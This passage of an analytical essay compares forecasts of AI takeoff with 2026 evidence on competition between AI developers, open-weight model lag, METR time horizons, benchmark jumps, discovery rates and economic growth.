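Epoch AI thinks developers who are behind gain most from training their models on a rival's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Around 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) can be enough to transfer the skills of a reasoning model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that this method cuts the computing power needed to keep up by a factor of several, but less than ten. Smaller models learn less from this training. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a set of hard science questions,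 while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scored 62.1% and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 33.8%.

Chinese developers released little of note for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against this kind of copying, and critics took this as proof that the developers depended on it. A commentary in the Chinese press, 佘 (2026), *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro proves the critics wrong, because it improved on its predecessor despite the stronger defences. The model is a useful counterexample, but Moonshot could still have used outputs that it or others had collected earlier.

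Theft, which Christiano fears, could spread a leader's methods even faster. But a thief would still need chips to use a stolen training method, so one with a tenth of the leader's computing power would probably fall behind again.

The richest companies have similar enough access to chips to keep several of them competing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

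### What keeps a leader ahead

The same spending shuts most other developers out. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Chinese developers can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud, and China may eventually make enough of its own. But Epoch AI thinks American export controls will probably keep the gap from narrowing much within two or three years.

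Once AI can do research, a company with more chips can also do more research, because it can run more copies of its best model. In April 2026 Epoch AI said the resulting gains were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected them to widen the gap between developers within a few years. METR's later estimate for Anthropic suggests that this has begun sooner than Epoch expected.

Revenue reinforces the advantage because it pays for more chips. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that companies with closed models may be able to train them directly on feedback from users. A developer that publishes its model for others to run gets much less of that feedback.

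A leader can also keep its best model to itself. Rivals can't train on that model's outputs, and may not know what is possible. Google at first offered two of its autumn models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, only to selected users. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems internally first. A company might give up some sales to keep a model secret if the model were worth more to its own researchers than to customers.

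### The leading companies in late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. The table gives the highest score that each developer had reached by each date.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Gap between first and third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | 58 | 57 | 50 | 8 |
| 28 October | 58 | 57 | 59 | 2 |
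| 18 November | 65 | 62 | 61 | 4 |

The lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index changed hands twice in this period. Google took it with Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), then lost it to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). GPT-6.2 Astra then took second place, scoring five points above OpenAI's previous best (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which ranked third (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). No public model had scored above 60 before Fable 5.2 came out in November, so Google was less than three weeks behind Anthropic on this index.

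Google was much further behind in September, when its Gemini 3.8 Flash trailed OpenAI's best model by 12 points on an older version of the index (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google closed that gap with a single release, Gemini 4 Argon.

The order of the companies also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of commercially valuable work such as chip design and finance. In late November, three Gemini 4 models led Arena's text ranking, while Fable 5.2 led its agent ranking (杨, 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*). Because the rankings disagree this much, a lead of a few points on any one of them is weak evidence that a company is ahead overall.

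Over a longer period, the gaps have hardly changed. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the three companies' best models were about four points apart at the end of 2025 and about three points apart in spring 2026. Each score is uncertain by several points.

This closeness is puzzling if Anthropic has been improving its models twice as fast as before while Google has not sped up. If the two had been level in October 2025 and Anthropic had then moved at twice Google's pace for a year, Google would now be where Anthropic was six months ago. Anthropic actually started about three months behind at the pace of the time, with a best score of 149.9 on Epoch AI's index in November 2025 against Google's 153.5. Even allowing for that, Google's expected lag would still be about four and a half months.

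Google may have sped up more than its October report suggested. Its best score on the Intelligence Index rose by 11 points in the seven weeks between Argon and Neon. Anthropic may also have a larger lead in private, since METR saw scores for models the company had not released. Public benchmarks can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show how quickly capability spreads beyond the leading companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared each major open-weight model with the first public proprietary model to match its score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

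The lag grows between releases and falls when a new model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days of the current lag have passed since then. The lag at release has shown no steady trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

Averages over longer periods show the lag widening slightly. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months from January to May 2026. The newer estimate counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless it is statistically clearly worse. If it has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, about what OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which it released eight and a half months apart.

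Open-weight models were much further behind in 2023. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 on SemiAnalysis's combination of four benchmarks. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had roughly matched GPT-4o. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out.

In cybersecurity, the gap between open-weight models and the frontier has narrowed. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025 and four to seven months behind by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months, but that estimate used different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

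All these estimates may understate the lag. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, and open-weight models do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Similarly, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives that model's score as 55 on the old version of the Intelligence Index, three points behind the leader. On the new version, which relies mostly on private questions and answers, it was 12 points behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

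The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If the leading models improve twice as fast as before, a model four months behind trails by as much progress as used to take eight months.

### The five views against the evidence

Christiano and Hanson expected several developers to stay close to one another, and so far they have. Hanson expected this because he thought firms would trade tools and knowledge. The leading companies do sell access to their models, but they keep their training methods secret, and much of what has spread between developers has been copied. Only a few companies are at the front, which fits the version of gradual change driven by spending on chips.

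*AI 2027* puts a Chinese rival a few months behind the leading company, close to Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on public tests. But the scenario follows one American leader, whereas three companies have recently been close enough to overtake one another. The distinctive prediction of models like this is that automated research will widen the lead of the company that achieves it first. Public test scores show no such widening, although AI already does much of the research.

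Yudkowsky expects one project to pull away only after its AI becomes good enough at improving itself, so close competition before that point doesn't refute him. AI greatly sped up research at Anthropic for a year without giving it a large public lead, which is some evidence that the threshold is not very low. If the leaders stay three weeks apart, one of them could gain a decisive strategic advantage only in a very short takeoff, or by preventing the others from speeding up. If progress were ten times faster than it is today, a three-week lead would equal about seven months of progress at today's pace.

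Drexler left open who would own AI services, so the gaps between companies are not evidence for or against his view. One company can control a system with many components, as Anthropic did with the 1,000 agents that divided up the work of formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Open-weight models are harder to classify, because thousands of firms can run their own copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot can't take those copies back, but very few of those firms have the chips to train its successor.

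## Have capabilities and the economy moved smoothly or in jumps?

Three companies can stay within weeks of one another whether they improve steadily or in simultaneous jumps. Models of takeoff differ on which to expect. Past technologies, AI test scores and economic statistics provide some evidence.

### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that had actually passed.

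The researchers found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years in 20 of the trends, but many of these trends were too noisy or too short for a discontinuity to mean much. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a discontinuity of more than a century that clearly departed from the earlier pattern. Ten events caused all of these, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, so 32% is a loose upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies.

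*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) uses transatlantic flight to explain how steady progress can cause a jump. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed that ocean liners reached in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But planes first needed a range of about 1,600 miles, and they kept getting faster in the meantime. The first plane to cross nonstop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ship.

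Jumps were also more common in measures that mattered less. The 16 trends that tracked features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. This pattern supports Christiano's claim that jumps are rare where many people are trying hard to make progress.

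Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception to smooth progress. Explosives had become roughly four times as powerful for their weight over about a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They required enormous investment and depended on a physical threshold, the critical mass for a chain reaction, so they are much closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind.

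Only two of the trends concerned AI, chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around 2012. Neither had a discontinuity of more than ten years' worth of progress, but two cases are too few to show that AI advances unusually smoothly.

### The length of tasks AI can do

The longest-running measure of AI agents is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to find the human time at which the model's chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI can keep working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI usually finishes several times faster than people do.

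METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the following doubling times. The last column converts them to yearly growth.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The figures depend partly on the choice of tasks. On METR's earlier set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which is about tenfold growth a year.

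In 2026, models' time horizons became too long for METR's tests to measure reliably. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, less than three months after the release of a model that managed about five. The confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long, and by May METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

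METR added much longer tasks in November. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but AI did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

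A steady doubling time also doesn't guarantee equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Measures of AI capability since 2023 mostly fit two straight lines better than one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves on four measures. On three, the best fit was a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. The jump came when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI Impacts had found a similar pattern in older technologies. In 14 of the 15 trends where the rate of progress changed sharply, at least one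 change coincided with a discontinuous jump.

But the jump was modest by the standards of a sudden takeoff. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by August 2025. Instead, he saw progress somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly increased the scale of training. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing power. There was no clear sign of a slowdown by November, when Kinniment and colleagues described research-related capabilities as improving rapidly.

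Success on these tests may exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure those horizons directly. But a large gap is plausible, because METR's tasks are clearer and more self-contained than most jobs.

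### Sudden gains on single tests

Scores on individual tests have often risen far more abruptly than the time horizon. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a reasoning test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment in it and leading AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

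Steady improvement can produce a rise like this if a task has many steps and any mistake ruins it. In the example below, the AI's chance of a mistake at each step halves every two months.

| Month | Chance of a mistake at each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 66% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 82% | 13% |
| 4 | 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 95% | 61% |
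| 8 | 0.25% | 98% | 78% |

Someone who looked only at the 100-step task would think that AI had suddenly learned to do it, but the same AI's progress on the 10-step task seems to be slowing.

This doesn't prove that the ARC-AGI-3 scores rose for the same reason. Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles, and the software around a model affects its score a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

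The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company had released about two months earlier.

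Whether that last step was a jump depends on the scale. In percentage points, Fable 5.2 gained about as much in two months as AI had gained in the previous eleven. The odds of success had been doubling about every three months, and on that scale Fable 5.2 made about four and a half months of progress in two. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that this problem affects every AI benchmark. A higher score usually means a better model, but equal gains in score may not be equal gains in ability.

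### Rates of discovery

Counting discoveries avoids some of these problems, because each is a real result outside any test. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes of pace in public records of software vulnerabilities, mathematics and algorithms.

Disclosed vulnerabilities had increased most sharply. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. Many of the new vulnerabilities found in other software were less severe, however. Across all software, disclosures were 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited was only 10% higher.

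The evidence for faster progress in mathematics was weaker. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists that year, but researchers were also writing more. Brand (2026) found in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that papers did not contain more results than before and that errors in mathematical theorems had not become rarer since 2022.

By December the evidence was much stronger. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

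An almost complete proof doesn't solve a mathematical problem, so steady progress could bring many problems of similar difficulty within reach at about the same time. Companies also spent heavily on trying to solve famous problems. Even so, solutions to so many different problems in a short time are better evidence of a real acceleration than any one test score.

Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithms, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish. Another was the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered it only from 2.3737 to 2.3713. Then in October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered it to 2.25, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

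By AI Impacts' method, this is a discontinuity of about 700 years relative to progress since 2010, or about 13 years relative to the average pace since 1969. AI has therefore caused at least one jump that exceeds the ten-year threshold on both trends. The jump may have little practical effect, since earlier record-breaking methods saved time only on matrices far larger than anyone uses.

### Growth, productivity and revenue

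Nothing comparable has happened to the economy as a whole. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). Part of this growth came from building data centres and other AI infrastructure, which raises output before anyone uses the AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

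At 4.3% a year, an economy takes about 16 years to double. There is no sign that either the four-year or the one-year doubling of world output in Christiano's test has begun. If the four-year doubling had started in January 2026 and the world economy grew by 3% in 2026, it would have to grow by about 25% in each of the next three years to double on time.

The revenue of AI companies, by contrast, has grown at an increasing rate. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate, mostly because of Anthropic. The price of renting AI chips, which normally falls by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months. Todd would expect prices to rise if AI were quickly becoming more valuable,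 but thought it was too early to tell whether this was happening.

By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had an annualised revenue of about $100 billion, less than a tenth of 1% of world output. If it kept growing 4.7-fold a year, it would equal nearly 2% of today's world output in July 2028 and about 40% in July 2030. Growth will almost certainly slow before then, but the example shows why national statistics could look ordinary until late in a takeoff. Revenue has also been growing faster than the tripling that Christiano gave as a rough dividing line between slow and fast takeoff in a simple economy, though revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's output.

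More AI use leads to a less than proportional increase in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If coding had the same weight as all the other work behind a release combined, those two figures would imply an elasticity of substitution of about 0.3, the same as Jones and Tonetti's main value for the whole economy. The match is partly luck, because the weights are a guess and 180% is the largest effect the researchers found.

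### Forecasts against results

Most forecasters expected less progress than this. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

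Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, a level the companies passed by July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September.

These errors are evidence against the view that AI would stall, but weaker evidence about whether progress was smooth or came in jumps. A forecast can be far too low because progress sped up or because it was fast all along. FrontierMath scores may also have risen suddenly for the same reason as scores on the 100-step task.

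### Which views the record favours

Economic growth has been ordinary so far, which is consistent with every view. Even Christiano expects growth to stay ordinary until AI can do much more of the world's work.

The time horizon and revenue figures fit Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. Weaker systems arrived first and have earned a lot of money, and the largest change of pace on the broad measures came with a visible new kind of model. But these figures cover only the period before AI can do all of its own research, so they can't rule out a later threshold.

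The faster trend since 2024 supports the idea of rapid takeoff through automated research less than it might seem to, because Epoch AI links it to reasoning models, which people developed before AI was doing much of the research. The later acceleration at Anthropic is better evidence for such a takeoff.

Bottlenecks explain both the gap between coding and software releases and the modest growth in productivity well. AI now matches professionals on about two-fifths of the Remote Labor Index, a varied set of complete projects. That result is harder to reconcile with Erdil's forecast that AGI is decades away. It is easier to reconcile with slow adoption, which limits how many clients will hand over such projects, not whether AI can do them.

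If the world economy grew by 9% or more a year while AI research still needed people for much of the work, that would be strong evidence for Christiano's view. If AI became superhuman at research while growth stayed near 3%, the economic warning he predicted would not have come, but that outcome would fit both Yudkowsky's forecast and the adoption argument.
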